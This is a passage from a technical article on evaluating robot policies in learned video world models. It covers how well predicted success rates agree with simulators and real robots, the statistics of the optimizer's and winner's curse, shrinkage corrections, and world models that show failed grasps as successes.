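The high correlations are less informative than they look, because the human score depends partly on video quality, which separates a 3 from a 2 and a 1 from a 0. Measures of visual quality would therefore correlate somewhat with the score even if quality were unrelated to predicting outcomes.

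The score also compares outcomes episode by episode, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the model ranks policies correctly. Suppose policy A actually succeeds in 60 of 100 episodes and policy B in 50. A model that predicts failure for ten of A's successes and success for ten of B's failures gets 90 percent of the outcomes right but ranks B above A. A model that, for each policy, predicts failure for 20 successes and success for 20 failures gets only 60 percent of the outcomes right, but its success rates are exact, so it ranks the policies correctly.

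In one experiment, Ma and colleagues also compared ways of giving their own model the robot's planned movements. They scored how well the generated arm followed the real path. The score was 0.158 with no action input, 0.162 when the network could consult the movements as a list of numbers, and 0.353 when the movements were drawn as a map aligned with the camera image. A model can't tell policies apart if its generated arm doesn't go where each policy sends it.

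A second experiment added a memory that keeps the first frame and some later ones, to stop objects and the camera angle from drifting. The memory improved picture quality throughout a 40-second rollout. Over the last eight seconds, FVD, a standard measure of distance from real video (lower is better), was 98 with the memory and 321 without it.

Their advice to add general videos of physical events to the robot recordings used for training has weaker support. They recommend this because it gave the highest average over seven quality measures, but most of the improvement came from photometric consistency, which they had found to correlate negatively with the human score. Excluding that measure, the average is 0.612 with the general videos and 0.619 without them.

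### The same policies in different models

The WorldArena benchmark allows a more direct comparison because it runs the same policies in several world models. *BWM* (2026), which introduces a world model of the same name, reports the results. The policies are five versions of π₀.₅, a vision-language-action policy, trained on 10, 20, 30, 50 and 100 percent of the available data. Each version ran from ten starting images on each of 50 tasks, and a vision-language model judged the rollouts. The reference results came from RoboTwin, a conventional physics simulator, not from a real robot.

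| World model | Pearson correlation over five policies |
|---|---|
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | 0.483 |
| IRASim | 0.658 |
| RoboScape | 0.863 |
| WoW | 0.959 |
| BWM | 0.978 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.986 |

The choice of world model can matter a great deal, but with five policies the confidence intervals are very wide. Fisher's method gives −0.70 to 0.96 for the lowest correlation and 0.80 to 1.00 for the highest. The difference between BWM and Ctrl-World is inconclusive. The policies were also fairly easy to rank, because a policy trained on ten times as much data is usually much better.

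Five of these models also have scores for video quality, and the models with better video do not consistently rank policies more accurately. WoW has the lowest overall video score of the five but a correlation of 0.959, while IRASim has a higher video score and a correlation of only 0.658. Ma and colleagues took many of their quality measures from WorldArena, so their strongest predictor, subject consistency, can be checked on these five models. Its correlation with ranking agreement is 0.05. Five models are too few to refute the competition results, but they do show that a laboratory shouldn't choose a world model by subject consistency alone.

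The BWM paper also compared several world models with a real robot, using one policy on six tasks with 25 trials per task. The policy succeeded 51 percent of the time on average on the real robot. Ctrl-World predicted 79 percent, WorldGym 78 percent and Cosmos-Predict 2.5 93 percent. The worst case was pushing a ball into a box, where the real success rate was 32 percent and those three models predicted between 80 and 100 percent.

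BWM's predictions were just as optimistic when its training data contained only successful rollouts: the average predicted success rate was 87 percent. Including failures lowered that average to 59 percent, cut the mean absolute error from 37 points to 15, and raised the correlation across tasks from 0.16 to 0.91. A model trained only on successes apparently tends to generate success whatever the policy does.

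This experiment tested only one policy, so it produced no ranking, but excessive optimism would also make a ranking less accurate. Cosmos-Predict 2.5 predicted 100 percent success on three of the six tasks, although the real rates were 64, 32 and 64 percent. On such tasks, the model can't give a better policy a higher score.

Ctrl-World had the best correlation in the simulated comparison, 0.986, but only 0.19 across the six real tasks. These results are compatible because the simulated correlation is across policies, with each policy's results averaged over 50 tasks, so errors that differ from task to task can cancel. The real correlation is across tasks for a single policy, so there is no averaging over tasks to cancel those errors.

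### Near-perfect rankings of eight policies

In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) report one of the closest matches so far. They chose eight versions of an OpenVLA-based policy whose success rates ranged from 29.3 to 85.0 percent in LIBERO, the conventional simulator they used as the reference. They ran each version from the same 300 starting states in LIBERO and in their world model, where a trained classifier checked every generated frame for success.

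The PrimeSim model ranked all eight policies correctly, for a Spearman correlation of 1.00, and its Pearson correlation was 0.99. Its predicted success rates were off by 2.8 points on average and 7.0 at most.

The comparison model, a general video generator given extra training on LIBERO recordings, did well by the usual statistics, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 and a Pearson correlation of 0.91. But its errors grew with the quality of the policy, and its three largest published errors are for the three best versions:

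| LIBERO success rate | Comparison model's error | Its prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 79.0% | −12.0 points | 67.0% |
| 82.0% | −12.7 points | 69.3% |
| 85.0% | −18.3 points | 66.7% |

The model therefore ranks the best version last of the three. As Davies and colleagues point out, underrating good policies makes a model much less useful for choosing between checkpoints. The loss here may be small, because picking the version in the middle row would lose only 3 points. It would be larger if the best version were far ahead of the others.

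The three best versions are only 3 points apart, a gap about as large as PrimeSim's average error. PrimeSim can still rank them correctly if its errors are similar for all three, but luck may also have played a part. With 300 independent runs in LIBERO itself, a difference of this kind would have a standard error of about 3 points. Using the same starting states on both sides of the comparison removes much of this noise, but it does not show that the order would stay the same with 300 new starting states.

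*Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports similar agreement with real robots. It compares the public RoboArena leaderboard with results from 4,188 rollouts of eight general-purpose policies in a video model, about 520 per policy. The Pearson correlation was 0.989 and the Spearman correlation was 0.970.

On the same benchmark, Badithela and colleagues found that Ctrl-World's agreement vanished once they removed a single weak policy. Such a policy can't fully explain the newer result. With eight policies, one swap between neighbours gives a Spearman correlation of 0.976, so the model must have ranked nearly all of them correctly. If the weakest were removed and the swap remained, the correlation among the other seven would still be 0.964. The distance between the eight policies still matters, since even thousands of real trials left some of the earlier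 policies tied.

### A ranking that cheaper sampling reversed

Most current video models generate frames by starting from random noise and removing it in a series of steps. Scardecchia and Yang (2026) show in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* that using fewer steps, which saves compute when running thousands of rollouts, can reverse a ranking.

They trained five world models that differed in how they compress images. A video model usually works on a compact code for each frame, called a latent. The encoder, which produces this code, normally learns only to reconstruct the frame. In two of the models, the encoder also learned to make the codes easy to predict over time. The "latent prediction" version learned to predict the next code from the current code and the robot's action. The "inverse dynamics" version learned to work out the action from two successive codes.

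The test followed WorldGym's procedure, with three policies (OpenVLA, Octo and RT-1-X) on 17 tasks and ten starting images per task. Each policy ran three times from every image. Scardecchia and Yang took the real success rates from the published evaluation of OpenVLA and correlated them with the predicted rates across the 51 policy-task pairs.

| World model | 10 sampling steps | 2 sampling steps |
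|---|---|---|
| Three models trained only to reconstruct | 0.49 to 0.57 | 0.15 to 0.21 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Latent prediction | 0.62 | 0.67 |

With two steps, the correlation fell sharply for the models trained only to reconstruct, because they now ranked Octo above OpenVLA. The correlations within each policy, which measure how well a model predicts which tasks are hard for that policy, changed by at most 0.14.

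That is a serious mistake because the two policies differ widely in quality. In human-run trials by Zhou and colleagues on the same type of robot arm, OpenVLA succeeded in 99 of 250 attempts and Octo in 2. A laboratory that tested its world model with ten sampling steps and then switched to two to save money could rank this pair wrongly without noticing, so the test has to use the same sampling settings as the later rollouts.

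The latent prediction and inverse dynamics models both kept the right order with two steps. The latent prediction model's advantage over the standard model with two steps was 0.45, far more than chance differences between tasks would explain. With ten steps the advantage was only 0.11, which could be chance (p = 0.076). Both comparisons used a single training run of each model, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the models were trained again. The pattern persisted when Scardecchia and Yang trained three of the models for twice as long.

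On 48 real episodes with known outcomes, the vision-language model used as the judge labelled all 24 successes correctly but also labelled 6 of the 24 failures as successes. If it had the same error rates for every policy in the generated videos, the measured differences in success rate between policies would shrink by a quarter, but the policies' ranking would not change.

Even the best correlation here, 0.67, is well below those of the tests with eight policies, partly because it compares real and predicted rates for individual tasks, each based on few trials. The models were also poor at predicting which tasks would be hard for RT-1-X, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.24 at ten steps.

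### Where agreement is high and where it is weak

The table below compares tests that ran several policies in a simulator or world model and have a published correlation. For tests that covered several models, the table gives the range of correlations.

| Test | Policies | Reference | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER, tested by Zhou and colleagues | 6 | Real robot | 0.13 to 0.94 by task, 0.82 on average success |
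| WorldArena, reported in *BWM* | 5 | Simulator | 0.48 to 0.99 |
| PrimeSim and comparison model, by Davies and colleagues | 8 | Simulator | 0.99 and 0.91 |
| RoboArena policies, in *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* | 8 | Real robot | 0.99 |
| WorldGym tasks, by Scardecchia and Yang | 3 | Real robot | 0.15 to 0.67 over policies and tasks |

All five tests and the Veo study use fewer than ten policies each, and two of the five tests use a simulator as the reference. Larger pools are rare, though Fu and colleagues used them, and Ariq and Ahmad used 45 policies per task.

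A simulator is a weaker reference than a robot because its images and physics are more regular than reality, and a model trained on LIBERO recordings only has to reproduce those. A high correlation shows that the model can learn an environment well enough to rank policies in it, but not that it could do the same for a real kitchen. However, a simulator makes it easy to run hundreds of trials per policy, which reduces noise in the reference.

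Agreement is highest when the policies differ widely in quality, the scenes resemble the training data, and the scores are averaged over many tasks. For example, the eight PrimeSim policies span 56 points, and the WorldArena policies differ tenfold in the amount of training data. Agreement is weaker for single tasks, for policies of similar quality, and for situations where nearly every policy fails. Late in development, laboratories face these comparisons most often, but the published tests contain few of them.

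Predicted success rates can be too low or too high. The Veo model's predictions were too low, and the PrimeSim comparison model underrated the best policies, while most of the world models in BWM's robot experiment predicted rates that were far too high. A laboratory therefore can't use the error measured in another model's test to correct its own model's predictions.

Results may also depend on who ran the test. Developers of a new model often report agreement close to 1, while some of the lowest figures come from people testing a model that someone else built. SIMPLER scored much higher in its original tests than in those of Zhou and colleagues, and Ctrl-World came first in WorldArena but couldn't distinguish between the six closely matched RoboArena policies. The tests also used different policies and tasks, so these results don't prove that developers favour their own models. They are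 still a good reason to rerun the test on the policies and tasks at hand before relying on a published correlation.

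## What perfect, absent and partial agreement each imply

Once the drawer laboratory has measured how well its model's predictions agree with reality, it can estimate how well the policy with the highest prediction in a fixed candidate pool will really perform, and how far the prediction will exceed that performance.

### One calculation for every outcome

Take a pool of 100 policies whose real values average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10. The model's predictions have the same average and the same standard deviation. Both are normally distributed, and together they form an oval cloud on the scatter plot, with correlation r. The expected real value of the policy with the highest prediction follows in four steps:

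1. Express each prediction P as a number of standard deviations above the average, z = (P − 50)/10.
2. The highest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, according to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The chosen policy therefore has a predicted value of about 50 + 10 × 2.51 = 75.
3. A policy whose prediction is z standard deviations above average has a real value that is, on average, r × z standard deviations above average. The rest of its real value is unrelated to the prediction.
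4. Choosing by prediction favours a high z but has no effect on the unrelated part, which averages zero.

The result is

expected real value = 50 + 10 × r × 2.51

| Correlation r | Predicted value of the chosen policy | Its expected real value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 75 | 73 |
| 0.6 | 75 | 65 |
| 0.3 | 75 | 58 |
| 0 | 75 | 50 |
| −0.6 | 75 | 35 |

The best policy in the pool is also worth about 75, because the real values have the same distribution as the predictions. The gap between the last two columns is therefore both the average overstatement and the expected regret.

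The r in the formula is the correlation with the true values in this pool. A correlation measured with few real trials is usually lower than r because of attenuation, and one measured on a set of policies more varied than this pool is usually higher because of range restriction.

### Perfect agreement

If r is 1, the laboratory can deploy the policy with the highest predicted value without trying the other 99, and its regret is zero. If only the order is perfect (a Spearman correlation of 1), the choice is just as good, but the predicted value may still be wrong.

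The order doesn't have to be perfect. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, study models that stand in for costly experiments of any kind. They prove that a model's choice is within ε of the best candidate in every possible pool exactly when the model never inverts two candidates whose real values differ by more than ε. A laboratory that doesn't care about differences of 2 points can therefore ignore inversions between policies whose real values differ by less than that.

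These conclusions apply only to policies, tasks and rollout lengths like those in the test. In experiments by He et al., for example, MuZero models from early in training were much less accurate for later policies than for the policies they were trained with. Even when the ranking is correct, the best policy in a poor pool may be too bad to deploy.

A correlation of 1.0 doesn't prove that the model is perfect. Suppose the model is exactly right about most policies but greatly overrates one in 50, perhaps because the drawer it generates slides shut whenever the arm sweeps past. A test on eight randomly chosen policies will include none of the overrated ones 85 percent of the time, and will then show perfect agreement. But a pool of 100 policies will contain at least one of them 87 percent of the time, and the laboratory will choose an overrated policy if it has the highest predicted score.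 A test would need about 150 policies to have a 95 percent chance of including one.

Small errors spread over all the policies matter much less. By Fisher's method, PrimeSim's correlation of 0.99 over eight policies is compatible with a true correlation of 0.94. At that correlation, the laboratory would lose only 1.4 points on average in the pool of 100.

### No relation

If r is 0, choosing by the model is the same as choosing at random. The chosen policy is worth 50 points on average, although its predicted value is 75.

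The laboratory does no worse than it would by choosing at random, but it usually has a better alternative. For example, if the robot already runs a policy worth 60, replacing it with the policy the model ranks highest would lose 10 points on average and make the robot perform worse 84 percent of the time.

In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show how large such false gains can be. They simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, in which no policy could raise employment above the level of random assignment. They then applied a published method that trains a model on past placements, uses it to find good assignments, and uses a model again to estimate the improvement. The estimated gains were around 60 percent. Earlier studies of refugee matching had used this type of estimate and reported gains of 22 to 75 percent.

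The usual safeguards don't rule this out. Bastani and colleagues construct cases in which the model is accurate on held-out data, stable and well calibrated, and a second model, trained on separate data, evaluates the policy. The estimated gains can still be exaggerated by any amount, because both models can have the same bias where data is scarce, and the optimiser favours policies that benefit from that bias.

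Their simulation searches a huge number of possible assignments, so it is a harsher case than a pool of 100 finished policies. The simulation also doesn't show that the published gains were false. According to Bastani and colleagues, the developers of one matching algorithm have since established gains with estimates that don't depend on a model.

Before rejecting a model, the laboratory should check whether its test could have detected a useful one. UConn's *r Critical Value Table* lists how far an observed correlation must be from zero to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

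| Policies in the test | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.36 |

Using a model with a true correlation of 0.6 to choose a policy would gain the laboratory 15 points over choosing at random. But a test with eight policies would give a significant result only about a third of the time, even if their real values were known exactly. With 20 real trials per policy, attenuation lowers the expected correlation to about 0.4, and the test would give a significant result about one time in six. Detecting such a model 80 percent of the time takes about 20 policies with exact real values, or nearly 50 with 20 trials each. A weak correlation from eight policies may therefore mean only that the test was too small.

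A negative correlation is worse than none if it is real. At r = −0.6, the policy with the highest prediction actually scores 35 points on average, and the one with the lowest scores 65. But a model with no relation to reality gives a negative correlation in half of all tests, and the −0.55 that Badithela and colleagues found came from only three policies. The laboratory should therefore reverse a ranking only if the negative correlation persists with new policies and has a known cause. One possible cause is a model in which fast movements usually fail, used on a pool where the better policies are faster.

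### Partial agreement

At r = 0.6, the model is still useful for choosing a policy. The chosen policy is worth 65 points on average, 15 more than a random choice, and is worse than the average policy only about 4 percent of the time. However, its value is on average 10 points lower than predicted, and it falls short of its prediction about eight times in nine.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this disappointment in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it arises even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that each option's error averages zero. Suppose three policies all have a real value of zero, and the errors in their predictions are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the three predictions then averages 0.85 points. With ten policies, it averages 1.54.

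The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out. Call the chosen policy c and the really best one b, and write P for predicted and R for real values. Then

P_c − R_c ≥ P_c − R_b ≥ P_b − R_b

The first step holds because b is really at least as good as c, and the second because c has the highest prediction. If the predictions are unbiased, the last difference averages zero, so the first difference averages zero or more. It averages zero only if the chosen policy is always one of the best.

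The curse is weaker when the policies' real values differ. If the three values are 1 point apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.54 points and the choice is right 73 percent of the time. If they are 2 points apart, the figures are 0.21 points and 92 percent. The disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05, which made the curse seem to fade much faster than it does.

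Shared errors also reduce the decision-maker's average disappointment. In another of Smith and Winkler's examples, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, and the decision-maker picks an option with such an estimate. If both errors are always the same, the chosen estimate is too high half the time, and there is no disappointment on average.

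*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out that the curse makes the naive estimate of the decision's value too optimistic but doesn't make the decision bad.

The size of the overstatement depends on how widely the predictions are spread. In the pool of 100, they have the same spread as the real values. If each prediction were instead the real value plus an unrelated error, a correlation of 0.6 would give the predictions a standard deviation of 10/0.6 = 16.7 points, and the highest would be about 92. The chosen policy's real value would still be 65 on average, because it depends on the correlation and not on the spread of the predictions, so the overstatement would be 27 points instead of 10.

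The winner's curse can affect even a single candidate, if the laboratory adopts it only when the model rates it above the current policy. The following example is adapted from *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026). Suppose a new policy is really 10 points worse than the current one, and the error in its predicted advantage has a standard deviation of 10 points. The model will rate the new policy higher 16 percent of the time, and in those cases it will overestimate the policy's advantage by an average of 15 points.

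### Correcting the prediction by shrinking it

The remedy for the overstatement is to move each prediction towards the average:

corrected value = 50 + r × (σ_R/σ_P) × (P − 50)

Here σ_R and σ_P are the standard deviations of the real and predicted values. They are equal in the pool of 100, so at r = 0.6 the laboratory should expect a real value of 65 when the prediction is 75. The same fitted line, with slope r × σ_R/σ_P, corrects calibration errors.

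Smith and Winkler make this kind of correction with Bayesian statistics. The decision-maker starts with a prior, a distribution describing how good the options are likely to be before any analysis. Combining the prior with the noisy estimates gives each option a corrected expected value, called the posterior mean. Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean causes no disappointment on average, because each posterior mean already allows for the error in the estimates. But *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) notes that this holds only if the prior matches reality. People who are unsure tend to choose a prior that is too wide, so they correct too little.

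Shrinking every prediction by the same factor keeps the policies in the same order, as does any correction with a positive slope, so the chosen policy and its regret stay the same.

The choice can change if some predictions are more reliable than others. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One box is labeled 50, which is exact. The other nine have very noisy estimates, the highest of which is 60, but each actually holds 45 coins. Someone who picks the box with the highest estimate therefore gets 45 coins instead of 50.

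A laboratory could face the same problem with a policy that is very different from the model's training data. Suppose that policy has a prediction of 75 and a factor of 0.3, while a more familiar policy has a prediction of 70 and a factor of 0.8. Shrinking both predictions toward 50 gives 57.5 and 66, so the familiar policy is the better choice. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction for online experiments that lets the amount of shrinkage vary in this way.

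Hu and Tang tested shrinkage on language models that rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time. They compared each version's score on a small set of questions with its score on held-out ones. With 16 questions, the winner's real lead over the average version was only 1 to 51 percent of its measured lead, depending on the setting. The measured leads were 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinking them brought their average within 0.6 points of the real average lead. These errors came from having few questions, not from a learned environment model, but the same formula applies.

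In a small test, the shrinkage factor is very uncertain. A correlation of 0.60 over eight policies has a Fisher interval from −0.18 to 0.92, so the expected real value of the policy chosen from the pool of 100 could be anywhere from 45 to 73.

### Larger pools and shortlists

With more policies to choose from, the chosen policy gets better, and the model overestimates its value by more. The table uses the same averages and spreads as before, with r = 0.6.

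| Policies in the pool | Predicted value of the choice | Expected real value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65 | 59 | 6 |
| 100 | 75 | 65 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 82 | 69 | 13 |

Ariq and Ahmad looked for this effect by drawing pools of different sizes from their 45 policies. On a simulated walking task, average regret (on a normalised scale) rose from 0.047 to 0.083 as the pool grew from 8 policies to 32. On a running task, where the model's ranking was almost perfect (a Kendall correlation of 0.96), regret fell from 0.0011 to 0.0001. For each task, all the pools came from the same policies and the same model, so the experiment shows that regret can grow with the pool but not how often it does.

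Partial agreement is more useful for shortlisting policies than for choosing the final one. At r = 0.6, if the laboratory tries the model's top five policies on the robot and keeps the best, it can expect a real value of about 72, provided the trials are precise. It can expect 65 from the model's first choice alone and about 62 from the best of five random policies.

### Why a high correlation is not a guarantee

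The formula gives an average for normally distributed errors, but real errors can follow other distributions. Hu and Tang found that the normal-distribution version overstated how much of a measured lead was real when a few candidates were far worse than the rest.

Ma and Zhao construct a case in which a model's predictions have an R² of almost 1, yet a single choice based on them is the worst possible. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of the squared prediction errors to the sum of the squared deviations of the real values from their average, so exact predictions give an R² of 1.

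Suppose half of the 100 policies have a real value of 1 and the other half 0. The model predicts every value exactly, except that it gives one of the worthless policies a value of 1.1. The squared error is 1.21 and the squared deviations add up to 25, so R² is 1 − 1.21/25 = 0.95. The Pearson correlation is 0.98. But the worthless policy has the highest prediction, so the laboratory chooses it and gets a value of 0 when it could have had 1. With 1,000 policies and the same single error, R² would be 0.995 and the laboratory would still choose the worthless policy.

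Only the errors for the best policy and the chosen one limit the regret, so exact predictions for all the other policies don't help.

Ma and Zhao's worst case is artificial, but R² was also an unreliable guide to regret in their experiments. They trained 432 predictors on three tasks for which they knew every right answer, and used each predictor to choose from pools of 100 candidates. The rank correlation between R² and regret had a magnitude of 0.59 to 0.80 on two tasks that involved choosing the settings of a learning program, but only 0.33 to 0.38 on a third that involved choosing neural network designs.

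Ma and Zhao's other limit depends on the number of candidates, N. If the prediction errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected over-prediction of the chosen candidate is at most 2σ√(ln N), even if the errors are correlated. They also show that it grows at this rate if all the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normal.

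In that case, errors with a standard deviation of 10 points lead to an average over-prediction for the winner of 25 points with 100 policies and 39 points with 10,000. Each extra policy adds less than the one before, but the average keeps growing. A laboratory that screens thousands of versions because rollouts in the model take little compute should therefore expect a larger error in the winner's prediction than if it had screened a hundred.

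## Finding the causes of partial agreement

Most ranking tests end in partial agreement. A laboratory that knows the cause may be able to repair the model, or at least avoid the comparisons it gets wrong. The scatter plot is a good place to start, because different faults move the points off the diagonal in different ways.

### Patterns in the scatter plot

In the table, measured success is on the horizontal axis and predicted success on the vertical one.

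| Pattern | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| All points equally far above or below the diagonal | An error that affects every policy alike, such as a model that makes one step of the task too easy | Find the step where generated and real rollouts part |
| Flattened line, with weak policies too high | Failures shown or scored as successes, or noise in the real trials | Replay real failures in the model and let people judge them |
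| Strong policies too low | Successes lost in the model, or rollouts that end too early | Replay real successes, then allow more time |
| One policy far off the line | Behaviour missing from the training data, a mistake in converting its actions, or chance | Run it again, then watch its rollouts |
| A separate line for each policy family | Errors that depend on how a family moves | Fit each family separately and compare its errors on replayed actions |

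A constant offset doesn't change the ranking, so it needs repair only if the laboratory wants to use the predicted rates themselves.

A flattened line is more serious. Suppose the model turns a share q of all failures into successes. A policy with a real success rate p then gets a predicted rate of

p + q(1 − p) = q + (1 − q)p

With q = 0.4, the model predicts a 52 percent success rate for a policy that actually succeeds 20 percent of the time, and 88 percent for one that succeeds 80 percent of the time. The gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to 36. The order stays the same, but other errors can now reverse it more easily. The order can also change if q differs between policies. If A succeeds 60 percent of the time with q = 0.2, and B succeeds 50 percent of the time with q = 0.6, the model predicts 68 percent for A and 80 percent for B.

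A judge that marks the same share of failures as successes produces the same line, so you can't tell from the plot alone whether the video or the judge's verdict is wrong. Noise in the real trials also flattens the line. If the policies' true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points and each policy gets 20 trials, even a perfect model's fitted line has an expected slope of only 0.44. New real trials of the policies with the highest and lowest measured rates would reveal this noise, because those rates would move closer together.

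Strong policies fall below the diagonal when the model turns real successes into failures, for example because an object slips out of a generated gripper. If this happens to the same share of every policy's successes, the error grows with the success rate, much as it did for PrimeSim's comparison model.

A single outlier may be due to chance. If eight policies each succeed about half the time and each gets 20 real trials, the furthest outlier will typically be 19 percentage points off the diagonal even if the model is perfect. If the policy stays off the diagonal after more trials, the laboratory can look for something unusual in its behaviour, such as the fast shove that only version J used to shut the drawer.

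### Invented success

The best-documented fault is that the model shows success after actions that fail in reality. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that compares generated videos with real recordings of the same actions. In one of its examples, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit but the generated gripper picks it up. In closed loop the error compounds, because a policy that sees the fruit in its gripper will start carrying it to the bowl.

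The usual explanation, which fits BWM's results, is that the training data consist mostly of successful demonstrations, in which an object nearly always rises after the gripper closes on it. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) states the problem more formally. If the data contain only one action for each situation, a model that ignores the action can fit the outcomes just as well as one that uses it. If the data also include a second action from the same situation with the opposite outcome, a model that ignores the action can do no better than give both a 50 percent chance of success, so training favors using the action.

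Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observed the flattened line in *GroundedDream*. They ran checkpoints of several policies in closed loop, both in world models and in the LIBERO simulator. Ctrl-World and their own model before its repair overestimated success, especially for weaker checkpoints, which narrowed the estimated gaps between policies.

The repair starts with recordings of a policy's own successes and failures. A second network learns to distinguish generated rollouts from recordings with the same starting image and actions, and the world model learns to reduce the difference. The second network scores several chunks together because a bad grasp may not be visible until the arm lifts.

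The repair raised the correlation between predicted and simulator success from 0.53 to 0.91 for checkpoints of the policy π₀.₅, and from 0.82 to 0.96 for π₀. These correlations pool several tasks, so differences in task difficulty probably contribute to them.

Another experiment avoids that problem by keeping the policy and task fixed. Liu and colleagues moved a bowl outside the range of positions in the world model's training data and ran the policy from 25 starts. The policy's success rate in the simulator fell from 68 percent to zero. The original model predicted a fall from 60 to 36 percent, and the repaired model predicted a fall from 64 to 4 percent. On a second task, the policy's success rate in the simulator fell from 84 to 68 percent. The repaired model predicted the size of the drop correctly but overestimated both rates by 8 points.

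In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to correct invented success without collecting new failures. They altered the actions in existing recordings, generated videos of what would follow, and trained a vision-language model on human labels to spot visible faults, such as an object rising without being held. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the world model for videos with fewer faults. On 160 altered action sequences, human raters found faulty interactions in 48 percent of the videos before this training and 6 percent afterwards.

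They also tested how well the finished model, DreamTrue, predicts policies' success rates. DreamTrue replayed 240 action sequences that four policies had produced in the RoboTwin simulator, and people judged the resulting videos. Across 24 combinations of policy, task and visual setting, its mean absolute error was 7.1 points, compared with 12.9 for Ctrl-World. Most of the improvement came from showing fewer failures as successes. Of the 144 sequences that had failed in the simulator, DreamTrue showed 12 as successes and Ctrl-World showed 26.

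The drop from 12.9 to 7.1 is between two different models, so it can't be attributed entirely to training on altered actions. DreamTrue also receives the robot's planned movements as rendered images, with corrected camera positions. The policies didn't react to the generated frames, so the test doesn't measure errors that arise in closed loop.

A reward for videos without visible faults penalises floating objects, but it doesn't measure whether a grasp that looks plausible would have held. Li, Li and colleagues acknowledge that when part of the scene is hidden, their method may reward videos that look right but are physically wrong.

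### Less optimism is not always better prediction

Xu and colleagues altered successful demonstrations, for example by weakening the grip, letting go of the object early or tilting the wrist, and ran each altered version in a simulator or on a robot to see whether it failed. They retrained released world models on both the failures and the altered attempts that still succeeded.

Some of these models output a score for expected success as well as a video. The table shows how retraining with the new recordings changed this score on two sets of LIBERO tasks, compared with extra training on the standard data. The new recordings came only from the first set. A score above 0.5 counts as a prediction of success. The last row gives the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

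| | LIBERO-Goal, standard data | LIBERO-Goal, retrained | LIBERO-10, standard data | LIBERO-10, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures predicted to succeed | 80% | 30% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Successes predicted to fail | 31% | 38% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Chance of scoring a success above a failure | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

On LIBERO-Goal, the retrained model distinguishes successes from failures better, although it also rejects more successes. It predicts success for 30 percent of failures, which is the best result of four retrained models; the other three did so for between 38 and 43 percent. On LIBERO-10, the model predicts failure for almost everything, so the very low share of failures it predicts to succeed is not evidence that it can tell them from successes.

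Training can produce this kind of pessimism by accident. When Xu and colleagues labelled every altered attempt as a failure, including 580 that had succeeded, the model became less optimistic about the failures in its training data than the properly trained model. But its average score for the successful actions in that data was only 0.147. A laboratory therefore has to report errors on both successes and failures.

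The kind of failure in the training data also matters. With 140 failures of each kind and the same amount of training, training on altered demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between the average scores of successes and failures. Training on fresh failures by a policy produced a gap of only 0.014 and lowered both averages. This fits the argument about contrasting actions, since the altered demonstrations share their opening actions with a success, but the two sets also differed in the type and timing of the failures.

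### Right success rates, wrong failures

A model can also predict a believable success rate while showing failures that don't happen in reality. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this. Its main experiment ran five policies on 20 RoboTwin tasks, with 50 rollouts per policy on each task, in the simulator and in seven world models. Smaller experiments used LIBERO and a real G1 humanoid robot. Experts labelled how and at which stage each failed rollout went wrong.

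The five policies' success rates in the best world model, DW05, had a correlation of 0.597 with their success rates in the simulator, calculated within each RoboTwin task and averaged over tasks. Running the simulator a second time gave a correlation of 0.942 with the first run, so random variation explains little of DW05's shortfall from a perfect correlation.

In WorldFailBench, the correlation was 0.173 for Ctrl-World and 0.039 for BWM. Both reached about 0.98 in WorldArena. Both benchmarks use RoboTwin, but WorldArena averages over 50 tasks and compares versions of a single policy, while WorldFailBench correlates success within each task and uses three versions of π₀.₅ plus two policies of other designs. It isn't clear how much each difference contributes to the gap, but a laboratory that needs a policy for one task shouldn't rely on a correlation between averages over 50 tasks.

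Agreement on how policies failed was even weaker. The models' rates for two kinds of failure, choosing the wrong target or order of steps and carrying out a sensible step badly, differed from the simulator's by an average of 15.9 to 33.5 points across policies. A second simulator run differed from the first by 6.1 points. For the stage at which policies failed, DW05's correlation with the simulator was 0.052, compared with 0.903 for the second run. In one task, where the robot sorts blocks by size, the policy FastWAM failed while grasping the small block in 66 percent of simulator rollouts and while placing it in 16 percent. In the model DreamDojo, the figures were 6 and 46 percent.

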